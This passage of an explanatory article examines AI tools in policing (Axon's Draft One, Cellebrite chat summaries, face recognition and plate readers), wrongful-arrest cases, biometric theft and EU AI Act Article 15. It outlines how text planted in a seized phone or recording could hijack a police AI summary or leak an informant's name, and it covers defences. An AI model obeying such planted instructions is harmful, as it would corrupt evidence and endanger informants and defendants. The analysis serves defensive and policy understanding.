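Police also use language models to process text and speech. Axon, a maker of body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. It drafts a police report from the camera's audio, and an officer then edits and signs it. Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from seized phones, offers AI summaries of chat messages. In both cases, the person under investigation may have supplied much of the model's input.

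No one appears to have publicly demonstrated prompt injection against a police tool through a seized file or recording. The attack is plausible, because planted text has already hijacked email assistants, and malware authors have addressed text to AI tools that inspect their files. In 2021, the messaging company Signal also showed that a specially made file on a phone could run code in Cellebrite's software and alter its reports. Signal's file exploited a conventional software flaw, but it would reach police tools in the same way, through a seized phone.

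Speech can also end up in a report by accident. In Heber City, Utah, AI software picked up the audio of *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog. An officer could easily spot that mistake. Investigators would find it much harder to notice that a model had left an important conversation out of its summary of 50,000 messages, because they use the summary to avoid reading them all.

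A suspect would probably be unable to practise the attack, because police tools are not sold to the public and the suspect doesn't see the summary. Investigators can limit the damage by keeping an unaltered copy of the phone's data and searching it by other means as well. AI-drafted police reports are harder to check if nobody keeps the original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One didn't save its original drafts, so a court could not tell which words came from the model. California has since required police to keep the first draft and disclose the use of AI.

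### Losses that money doesn't repair

Wrongful arrests give some idea of the harm a false match can cause, though the cases here were errors rather than attacks. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on video. The city later paid him $300,000. In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate, and officers held her at gunpoint. The city settled for $495,000.

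Human review failed in both cases because nobody made an independent check. An attacker who caused a false match could benefit from the same failure, and the innocent person would have the added difficulty of proving that somebody had tampered with the result.

Tainted evidence can affect far more people than the original target. In 2017, Massachusetts's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases because a laboratory chemist had falsified results. If an attack changed some of the summaries a police tool produced, and nobody could tell which, courts might have to re-examine every case that relied on the tool. Some guilty people could go free, and innocent people could stay in prison until their cases were reviewed.

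An informant whose identity is exposed can be killed. A hijacked assistant with access to intelligence files might reveal an informant's name, much as EchoLeak could have exposed office documents. In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the details of 9,483 officers and staff, and it estimated that the breach could cost up to £240 million, or about £25,000 per person. That breach didn't involve an AI system or identify informants.

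Stolen biometric data creates a different problem, because a victim can change a password but not a face or a fingerprint. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office. Storing templates instead of photographs gives only partial protection. Kim and colleagues list several earlier attacks that turned templates back into faces. Those faces matched the right person 94% to 98% of the time at a threshold of one false match per thousand.

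Some systems store a scrambled template, so the operator can replace it by changing the scrambling method. This helps if someone steals the templates, but not if they steal the original fingerprints. Faces are less secret than fingerprints, since many people publish photographs of themselves. A system that accepts a face as proof of identity therefore needs a liveness test or another check, even if nobody has stolen its database.

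### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, model evasion, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

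The Act's list of high-risk uses includes searching for people by their faces and evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, and its section on border control exempts travel document checks. The passport gates that morphs are designed to fool may therefore fall outside Article 15. The list doesn't name plate readers, and software that only drafts reports might also be exempt if it counts as preparatory work.

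These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An amending law postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Most police systems on the high-risk list fall under the earlier date. Until then, a police force that wants proof a face-search system can resist adaptive attacks will have to require the tests in its contract.
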